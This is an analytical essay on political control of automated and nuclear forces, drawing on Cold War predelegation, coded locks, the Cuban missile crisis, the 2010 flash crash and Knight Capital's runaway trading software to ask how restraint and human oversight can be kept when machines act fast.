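### Restraint that nobody reads

Bethmann took Russia's partial mobilisation as evidence that Russia might really fight, and he changed his policy. Governments often use armed force to communicate in this way. They fire a warning shot, hit an empty runway or hold back for a day, and rely on people on the other side to work out why.

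In January 2020 the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general, and Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Nobody died, although more than 100 soldiers were later diagnosed with brain injuries. Commentators asked whether Iran had deliberately avoided killing Americans, and the United States did not strike back. Leys thinks public doubts about the legality of killing Soleimani contributed to that decision. Iran's intentions remain uncertain, but American leaders could consider them. Software that classified the attack by the type and number of weapons would have recorded a heavy missile strike, and a rule for returning fire based only on that classification would have produced the same response whether or not anyone died.

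An automated system that isn't built to recognize signals of restraint will treat a pause as a period with no log entries and a deliberate near miss as an ordinary miss, perhaps lowering its estimate of the enemy's accuracy. Sending these signals is no easier. Software that chooses shots for the best chance of a hit will not miss on purpose unless it is programmed to, and the enemy may not be able to tell a deliberate pause from a crew reloading. When both sides use systems like this, neither government's restraint slows the other's fire, and each side's fire may keep triggering the other's.

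*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives another reason why fighting with machines is a poor way to signal to an enemy. War tests how much each side is willing to suffer. A government that fights with robots can kill without losing any of its own people, so it reveals little about how much it would endure. Its enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, widening the war or prolonging it. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in American drone campaigns.

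The loss of the Global Hawk in 2019 is partial evidence to the contrary. President Trump said he cancelled the strike on Iran because killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. It was easier for him to hold back because no one was aboard. So a government may find the loss of a machine easier to forgive, even if sending machines does little to show the enemy its resolve.

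Leaders could notice a lost message by comparing what their diplomats hear with what the system has recorded. If the other side's envoys complain that nobody answered their two-day pause, and no military report mentions a pause, the system has failed to report it. It is harder for leaders to tell whether their own message got through. If the enemy keeps firing at the same rate while they pause, its systems may have missed the pause, or its leaders may have understood it and decided to carry on.

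### What a human subordinate can do

People fail in these ways too. Onoda fought on for 29 years after Japan's surrender, and officers misread signals. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, the temperature inside had reached 45°C, and the crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them. The Americans didn't know B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes. In Leys's account, its officers already had authority to use them without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to consent to a launch because he did not believe the Americans were attacking, and under Soviet rules his refusal was enough to prevent it.

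Arkhipov had received no new orders and had heard the same explosions as everyone else, but he asked what they were for. An automatic defence can check whether a contact meets its criteria, but Arkhipov could also consider whether the criteria still made sense. He could do this on the spot, which matters when headquarters is out of reach.

Wiener observed that a slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Similarly, an officer who can see that an order no longer serves the government's purpose can also decide that he knows better than the government. Armies accept this risk because they train their officers for years, know something about their characters and can court-martial them if they disobey.

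The contrast between people and machines is less sharp than it was in 1960. A commander can give a current language model the purpose of an order as well as the rule, and the model might well point out that the garrison will need its harbour. But the prime minister then has to know in advance how the model will interpret her purpose in situations she has not thought of. Also, one dissenting officer was enough on B-59, but a hundred copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

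### Where automation works

Lindsay mainly asks which military jobs suit machines, and his answer depends more on institutions than on technology. He divides a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Today's AI mostly does the prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. Lindsay uses "judgement" to mean deciding which outcomes are worth having. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

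As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgement matter more. Institutions supply both by setting standards that make records comparable and by settling arguments about an organisation's aims. Commercial AI has flourished where companies and laws do this well. In war, there are few comparable cases to learn from, the enemy tries to be unpredictable, and governments quarrel over their own aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as supply, personnel and medicine, and worst in the confusion of combat.

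David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could specify the software's task in advance or test the software in realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. In Vietnam, there were debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

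Lindsay's account fits the case of the island in the strait, because the navy has data on launchers but only the government can say what a withdrawal is worth. His forecast that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be" has held up less well. Ships' guns had already been firing at that speed for decades when he wrote, and software now helps to produce a thousand targets a day. His theory may fit this use of software better than his forecast did, because choosing targets from a database is closer to office work than to combat.

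Lindsay says he cannot yet answer whether AI will work differently in war, or whether war will change to suit AI. His theory also leaves a gap on political control. Automatic missile defence is about as orderly as combat gets, with known physics, fixed criteria and trained crews. By Lindsay's reasoning it is a good candidate for automation, and it does work, but too fast for any minister to intervene. Institutions can put judgement into a system before it starts, but Lindsay does not explain how a new judgement would reach it while it is running.

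He also does not say what happens when two well-run systems meet. Each navy in the strait has its own doctrine, data and lawyers. Without a prior agreement between the two governments, neither system has a rule for interpreting a pause by the other side.

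## How did nuclear states keep their weapons under political control?

Since the 1950s, governments with nuclear weapons have needed forces that could still fire if an attack killed their leaders or cut the forces off from them, but that would not fire in any other circumstance, however alarming. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called this the "always/never" dilemma. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never without such an order. A blog post, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Scott Sagan's view that leaders who demanded both had asked American commanders "to do the impossible".

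The two demands conflict most sharply when a commander hears nothing from the capital. He should fire if the leaders are dead and wait if a cable has failed, but the silence could mean either. If he has orders to wait, an enemy can disarm him by killing a few people, and if he has orders to fire, a broken cable can start a nuclear war.

### Permission in advance

One method was predelegation, permission given in advance to use force if stated conditions arise. President Eisenhower first granted it in the mid-1950s, for the air defence of the United States. In May 1957 he authorised a wider version, which his officials spent more than two years turning into instructions. He approved the instructions in late 1959, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that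 gets secret documents released.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions, parts of which are still secret. They authorized a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons if a submarine launched missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack struck the country, or Soviet or Chinese forces made a major attack on a large American force. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command (the American bomber and missile force), US forces in Europe and the Atlantic command. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or whoever had taken his place.

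Orders to individual commands added further checks. Before acting on its own, Strategic Air Command had to confirm a nuclear attack through procedures the president had approved and establish that it could not contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The Atlantic commander had to tell his bomber crews that headquarters might call them back before they reached their targets (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). A February 1957 draft limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president (The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*).

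Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted nobody to assume authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Only six or seven commanders would read the document, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody. Eisenhower wanted them to understand his purpose as well as his rules, and he could reasonably hope they would because there were so few of them.

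The instructions were still dangerous because they did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had doubts about this, but Burr thinks he tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that delegating nuclear use to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable. The instructions apparently stayed in force under Kennedy and Johnson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. No attack ever met their conditions, so nobody knows how well the wording would have worked.

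The Korean War tested a much looser delegation, with conventional forces. *Presidential Control of Force* (George, 1967) describes how General Douglas MacArthur's victory at Inchon in September 1950 led President Truman to adopt a new aim, the unification of Korea. On 8 October Truman approved an order that, if Chinese forces intervened, MacArthur should continue as long as he judged that he had "a reasonable chance of success".

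The Chinese did intervene in late October, and after some sharp fighting they broke contact. By mid-November Truman's main advisers were worried, because MacArthur's troops were dispersing across the north as he prepared to march to the Chinese border. The generals and the secretary of state each thought the other should raise the danger with Truman, and nobody did. In late November the Chinese attacked and drove the Americans into the longest retreat in their history.

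MacArthur had not exceeded his orders. Truman's permission depended on MacArthur's own judgment, whereas the permission Eisenhower later gave depended on events, such as a missile launch. Eisenhower's permission also ended when the commander could reach the president. MacArthur could reach Washington throughout November 1950, but his permission stayed in force because nobody withdrew it.

### Locks, pairs and the Dead Hand

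Predelegation loosens control so that weapons will work when leaders need them, while permissive action links (PALs) tighten it. A PAL is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people the locks should stop, but says the original worry was America's allies.

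The first locks on nuclear weapons were simple. An official description published by The President and the Bomb mentions four-digit codes and one type of lock that worked with a controller in the aircraft's cockpit. It describes the locks as supplements to administrative controls. A four-digit lock gave guards time to arrive, but it was not enough on its own, because a thief who tried one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 within 28 hours. Later versions were harder to defeat.

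A weapon locked with a permissive action link (PAL) is useless without its code, even to the people who are supposed to fire it. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. American missile submarines went without PALs for decades, largely because a code might not reach a submerged boat in a war. A PAL also checks only that somebody has the code, not whether the order still serves the government's aim.

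Two-person rules stop a single officer who is deranged, mistaken or bribed from acting alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one of them to reach both. The rule needs twice as many people, and it does little good if both officers believe the same false report. It also does not apply to the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. The Republic of Agora (2025), a study of that power, finds that presidents consulted advisers about nuclear use but did not always follow their advice.

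The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leaders were already dead. After a nuclear attack, command rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified the launches as a test of Perimeter.

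Blair wrote that Perimeter would launch automatically. Most later accounts describe it as semi-automatic. In these accounts, leaders had to activate the system in a crisis, it had to detect nuclear explosions and lose contact with the high command, and a small crew in a bunker then had to launch the rockets. If those accounts are right, Perimeter was a kind of predelegation in which sensors would check the conditions and junior officers would carry out the order.

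Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made a mistaken war less likely. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki and so a weak source, summarises his reasoning. A leader who receives a warning of attack, perhaps a false one, can activate Perimeter and wait, because the Soviet Union will retaliate even if he dies. Without Perimeter, he might feel he had to fire within minutes. This is a good argument while the leaders are alive, because they gain time to think. But if they died, nobody with political authority would be left to decide whether retaliation still served any purpose, or when it should stop.

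### What slipped in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy demanded their removal and imposed a naval blockade on weapons shipments, which he called a quarantine. He had read *The Guns of August*, Tuchman's account of leaders losing control in 1914, and had suggested that the Joint Chiefs read it too. He was determined to control his forces closely. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, used declassified records and the recollections of dozens of naval officers to examine how well he succeeded.

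The armed forces had plans for air strikes on Cuba and for an invasion. Kennedy feared that starting either plan would create pressure to finish it, so he approved the preparations one at a time. This gave him the alternatives that the Kaiser had lacked, but it also created a communications burden that he apparently did not foresee. Commanders could have started a whole plan with a one-line message, but now they had to send long, detailed instructions for every step, and naval message traffic more than tripled.

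Some of the most urgent messages took 48 hours to arrive, and some took longer to reach ships off Florida than messages had taken to reach the Taiwan Strait in 1958. When Captain Donald Lassell, at Key West, Florida, ordered his ships back to patrol the strait between Florida and Cuba, the order took 38 hours to travel about 150 miles. The strait would have gone unpatrolled for a day and a half if he had not also sent word by helicopter. The aircraft carrier *Essex* never received an order to join the blockade and was in place for its first task only because its admiral had guessed what was coming and moved early. Bouchard concludes that Kennedy was right to want control but that his methods reduced it.

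Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, clashed with Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, over who was running the blockade of Cuba. In the usual story, McNamara went to Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, and asked what would happen if a Soviet ship refused to stop. Anderson referred him to the Navy's rule book and suggested he go back to his office. The details are uncertain. McNamara told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his deputy went to Flag Plot at about ten every evening, but *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) places important events of those two days in a separate intelligence room next door. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuban Missile Crisis the 3 most surprising things you didn't know* reports at second hand that McNamara later called Anderson insubordinate.

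Anderson later recalled that he had wanted "a firm impediment" to any direct civilian control of his ships, but he does not seem to have disobeyed Kennedy. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, a famous study of the crisis, concluded that the Navy had resisted an order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. But Bouchard finds that the line was 500 nautical miles from Cuba's eastern tip when the blockade began and stayed there until 30 October, and he thinks Kennedy would never have tolerated a refusal.

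Both men had a point. McNamara's question was political because shots at a Soviet ship could have started a war. Anderson's officers never knew when the White House might take over an operation or drop it again. Civilian officials also had trouble following events. Notes by McNamara's deputy, published by the National Security Archive, confirm that a Coast Guard ship intercepted a Greek freighter off Key West. Officials then wanted to know whose orders the Coast Guard was following.

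On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. By most accounts, Soviet officers on the island gave the order without approval from Moscow. Four days earlier, Kennedy had decided that if this happened, the military would be expected to recommend an immediate strike on the missile site, but only he could order it, or McNamara if he was unavailable. The shooting clearly met the conditions for a strike, but Kennedy held back to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to answer his latest proposal. Khrushchev accepted it the next day. If the strike had been automatic, American bombs would have hit Soviet troops for something their government had not ordered.

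The submarine B-59 met American warships on the same day. Kennedy was worried about a clash with a submarine, and the blockade's rules let ships fire on a submarine that threatened them. Yet the White House did not try to direct the pursuits, although it could have followed them by radio. One admiral told Bouchard that civilian leaders saw hunting submarines as a support operation. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 31 October the Navy forced another Soviet submarine to surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

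How close B-59 came to firing its nuclear torpedo is less certain than Arkhipov's fame suggests. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who was on board. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo to be assembled, a description the National Security Archive calls controversial. Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other Soviet officers. All three agree that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind, and Peace News thinks it likely that Arkhipov helped persuade him.

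Arkhipov described a different danger. In 1997 he recalled that after B-59 surfaced, an American aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He said Savitsky might have dived at once, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. The National Security Archive notes that Arkhipov played down his own part in this account. According to The National Interest's *Exposed*, two officers' approval would normally have been enough to fire, and Arkhipov, a third officer, was on board by coincidence.

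### George's requirements

George, a political scientist then at RAND, asked why Kennedy had preferred a blockade to the air strike many of his advisers wanted. He found seven requirements in accounts of their discussions and judged both options against them.

| A military option should | Air strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under the president's control at every step | Not rated | Met |
| Show clearly what the president wants and that he means it | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
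| Work reliably, with small forces and little unintended damage | Failed | Not rated |
| Give the opponent no urgent reason to escalate | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| Fit together with diplomacy | Failed | Met |
| Leave pauses for the opponent to think and reply | Not rated | Met |
| Not look like the start of a large war | Failed | Met |

For George, a president has control when he authorises each step and he, or somebody he trusts, can follow events and change the plan. Planners found that an air strike, which had at first looked quick and clean, would take a massive bombardment, including airfields and air defences, and might still miss some of the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy could divide the blockade into separate steps and stop between them.

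Pauses give the opponent time to see what has happened, consider any proposal and decide what to do, without other military activity confusing the message. Kennedy delayed the first boardings of Soviet ships to give Khrushchev more time. Later, during talks in Havana, the Navy resumed the blockade after a break, but its ships could only challenge vessels and needed the Joint Chiefs' approval to board them (Naval History and Heritage Command's *Abeyance and Negotiation*).

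A pause also has to be recognized as a signal. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) discusses the weeks in November 1950 when Chinese troops in Korea broke contact. The Chinese may have been following their usual guerrilla tactics. They may also have been waiting to see whether their first attacks had changed American policy. If they were waiting for a change, the signal failed, because MacArthur and Washington both took the quiet as a reason to worry less.

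George took his requirements mainly from books by Kennedy's own aides, who had reasons to make the decisions look orderly. Bouchard's evidence suggests that control was patchier in practice. The requirements also do not guarantee success. Lyndon Johnson's government recognised their importance when it bombed North Vietnam in 1965, but the attempt at coercion failed. George and colleagues acknowledge that close presidential control does not ensure success in a limited war or control over escalation.

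### Which methods suit automated forces?

The form of Eisenhower's orders would suit a ship's automatic mode quite well. An admiral could specify the events that allow a captain to switch it on, make the permission lapse when contact returns, and require an immediate report. Software could even enforce the lapse, whereas Eisenhower had to trust his commanders to honour it. Truman's order to MacArthur is the one to avoid, and programming a machine to continue while its estimated chance of success stays high would be very similar to giving that order.

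Coded locks could also be used on automated weapons, since a computer cheap enough for a drone can check a code. But a drone with no antenna, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, can receive a code only before launch. After that, its makers would have to rely on a timer or a boundary stored in its memory. A two-person rule would be far too slow for each shot at an incoming missile, but it would be practical for switching on automatic mode or adding a new kind of target, provided the second officer has some information that the first does not.

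The number of weapons in use causes more trouble. The United States had roughly 25,000 nuclear weapons in 1962, but they mostly sat under guard and nobody fired them at an enemy. Cheap drones go to scattered units that use them up and ask for more. If one launch in 100,000 went outside its limits, to take an invented figure, a force launching 5,000 drones a day would have one such failure about every 20 days. An official like Gates could not visit every unit to explain the spirit of its instructions.

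Governments also weigh "always" and "never" differently for conventional weapons. They accept expensive, inconvenient locks on a nuclear bomb because one unauthorised explosion could destroy a city. If a lock delays a ship's gun by ten seconds, the crew may lose the ship, while one stray drone will usually do limited harm. Commanders will therefore tend to favour readiness, even though a stray drone at a tense time could end a ceasefire.

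Perimeter is the worst model for conventional forces. A government that loses contact with its drones for an hour has usually not been destroyed, so it has little reason to let them treat lost contact as an order to attack. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) warns even nuclear states against reviving dangerous features they thought necessary in the Cold War.

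Kennedy's troubles with his own messages suggest that leaders should choose beforehand which few decisions to keep for themselves. His rule for the U-2 is a good example. He could impose it because the spy planes were unarmed and the country could bear the loss of one, whereas his ships kept the right to defend themselves. A navy could apply the same rule more easily to its uncrewed boats, since nobody aboard would die while ministers decided. But an enemy who learned of the rule might sink the boats one after another, so the rule would need a limit. Kennedy's restraint probably had a limit too. Bouchard thinks he would have ordered air strikes if the attacks on his planes had continued and Khrushchev's answer had been unsatisfactory.

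## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and is war like a market?

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev usually had hours between moves. The best records of machines responding to each other without such gaps come from finance. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The crash supports some fears of a flash war better than others.

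### Thirty-six minutes in May

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. They released their final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The E-mini trades only on an electronic exchange that the company CME runs from Chicago. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote much of the regulators' chronology in *The Flash Crash*. It runs as follows, in New York time.

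| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and end up holding only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
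| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it started |

The seller wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in price. Its program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally cautious, since the program sells slowly when few people are trading. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts within the previous year, using human traders and programs that took account of price and time.

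The rule failed because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. They bought contracts from the seller and quickly resold them, often to each other, and every resale counted as volume. Suppose each contract changed hands five times. Those five trades would raise the program's target for the next minute by 0.45 of a contract. The extra sales would be resold too, raising the following minute's target, and each contract sold would eventually lead the program to sell roughly 0.8 more. If each contract changed hands a little over eleven times, the program's own sales would create enough volume to keep it selling.

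Other traders spread the fall to the stock market. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it tracks, they bought the E-mini and sold the shares.

CME's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. A person can hardly work out what is going on in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by letting programs and a few quick people post new offers to buy.

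Many shares kept falling. Ordinary savers often leave a standing order to sell if a share drops below a certain price, and on 6 May these orders took effect when there was almost nobody to buy. Some shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, so sales at half the earlier price stood.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

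The joint report on the 2010 flash crash found that the selling began with an asset manager and that high-frequency traders at first absorbed it, as Daly points out in *The Telltale Trade*, which names the asset manager as Waddell & Reed. Many people at the time had assumed that high-frequency traders started the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that week, including the account on each side. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these accounts made about 34% of all trades by volume. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, but in the minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that much selling without breaking their own limits, and they did not try to.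 Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

High-frequency traders mostly did on 6 May what they did every day. On an ordinary day, their programs were good at taking the last offers at a price just before it moved. They accounted for about 34% of the buying by traders who accepted someone else's offer, but for 58% of it just before a price rise. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relation between these firms' holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. An earlier version of the paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two conclusions are compatible, because trading that does little harm when there are plenty of buyers can do a lot when there are few. The later version is more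 careful about cause. Its data also leave out orders that traders cancelled before anyone accepted them, which matter a good deal in a crash.

CME disputed the emphasis on the big seller. In a response reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the company argued that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. CME had an interest in defending its exchange, and the percentage can mislead because most of the 5.7 million were contracts traded back and forth, while the seller was only selling. The 75,000 contracts were more than twelve times the 6,000 that all the fast intermediaries together were willing to hold.

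American authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who admitted in 2016 that he had placed orders he meant to cancel. No account since has reduced the crash to one cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), the day after the report came out, that there was "no one culprit", and he was probably right. Investigators also found no single clear cause for the wild swings in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*.

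### A firm that could not stop its own machine

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost control without an opponent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, explains how.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted completed trades and signaled Power Peg to stop, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.

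On 1 August the eighth server ran Power Peg. The router made 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act, much longer than the 90 seconds a ship may have against a missile, but they did not know what to stop. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as warnings and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff could see huge holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

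Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its engineers tried to repair it while it was trading, and in one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. That set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

If Knight had disconnected the router at once and looked for the fault afterwards, it would have lost some business that morning. A captain who suspects a fault in his ship's defences cannot switch them off so easily, because the next contact may be a real missile. But a force can check that all its ships are running the same software before any missile is fired. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the Knight episode.

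### Price swings too fast for people

The flash crash lasted minutes, but the physicist Neil Johnson looked for events that were over before a person could react. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. It found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day.

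The sizes of the slower moves followed a familiar statistical pattern. The pattern broke down once the researchers included moves shorter than about a second. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this limit people can no longer take part and only machines compete in the market.

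Their model explains why such a contest might be rougher. Traders watch the last *m* price movements, recording each as up or down, and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. A program that must act in milliseconds has to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, and 1,600 programs would average 100 to a strategy. When there are more strategies than traders, the traders' buying and selling mostly cancel out, and the typical price swing grows with the square root of the number of traders, so a hundred times as many traders would make swings ten times larger. When traders crowd into a few strategies, the swing grows in proportion to their number, and the same increase would make swings a hundred times larger.

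In a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson suggested that the idea might also apply to cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare. The evidence does not show this. The data contain prices but not the traders' identities, so the researchers inferred the role of machines from the timing. The match with a grandmaster's reaction time may also be a coincidence.

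Later work has made the "machine contest" explanation less convincing. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) examined ultrafast price swings in 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 2021 and compared them with an earlier study of 2007 and 2008. Programs made about 92% of share trades by volume by 2019, so the study compares a mixed market with an almost entirely automated one. The swings looked much the same throughout. In the earlier period, single large orders set off 60% of them. In the later years, the biggest jumps tended to come when little was being traded, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before a swing began. Most swings happened just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers.

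Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that brief shortages of offers explain many of these swings better than rapid reactions do, and that it makes little difference whether the traders are people or programs. They do not rule out other mechanisms, and programs may be reacting to each other when they cancel offers. But if a single order can cause a swing when offers are short, most of the 18,520 swings are weak evidence of how two automated forces would behave. They still show that a price can move too fast for anyone to intervene.

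### Is war like a market?

Markets and war both involve fast opponents with hidden strategies. E-mini traders can see the size and price of waiting orders but not who placed them or why. Sarao's orders worked much like decoys in war. A fleet usually knows whose ships it faces, but not the rules their software follows.

On 6 May, however, buyers ran short. Some of the slower intermediaries stopped trading, which made prices fall further. Withdrawing a warship, by contrast, normally reduces the fighting, because there is one ship fewer to shoot or be shot at. Falling prices also tend to correct themselves, since somebody will eventually want a good share at half price. Military losses more often give a government a reason to hit back harder than a reason to make peace, so a flash war might not correct itself as the E-mini did within half an hour.

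The exchange could pause the E-mini because all trading in it took place on one system. Pauses worked less well for shares, which traded in many places. According to CME Group, shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in each of them, but orders went to other venues that may have had even fewer buyers. War resembles share trading in this respect, except that its venues include the sea, the air, satellites and computer networks, and no company runs any of them.

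CME stopped E-mini trading without asking traders for permission, but no one has the power to halt both sides of a war. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but each government has to switch off its own weapons, and the first to do so risks being attacked by the other. E-mini traders faced no comparable risk, because the halt applied to all of them at once. Even in finance, authority is divided. The SEC later reported to Congress on how strongly automated futures trading affects shares, but Barnes observes in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* that the report did not discuss supervising the two markets jointly.

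A shared exchange also keeps a single record of trades. Because CME had logged both sides of every trade, regulators could reconstruct the crash almost second by second, but it still took them nearly five months. After a clash at sea, each navy would have its own logs and good reasons not to share them, and each government would have perhaps a few hours to decide whether the other side had acted deliberately.

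War has no real equivalent to the cancelled trades. The United States eventually paid compensation for Iran Air Flight 655, but it could not undo the deaths. Markets cannot undo every trade either, and Knight was left with billions of dollars in shares it had not meant to buy.

Finally, traders want the market to open tomorrow. They accept pauses and cancelled trades that sometimes cost them money because they would lose more without an exchange, whereas enemies may want to destroy each other's forces. The difference is one of degree, since enemies can also share an interest in restraint. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev each had an overwhelming interest in the other keeping control, but they had no standing rules to rely on and had to work out their restraint during the crisis. Distance and limited ammunition do make war easier to restrain than a market, where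 an order to sell costs almost nothing to send.

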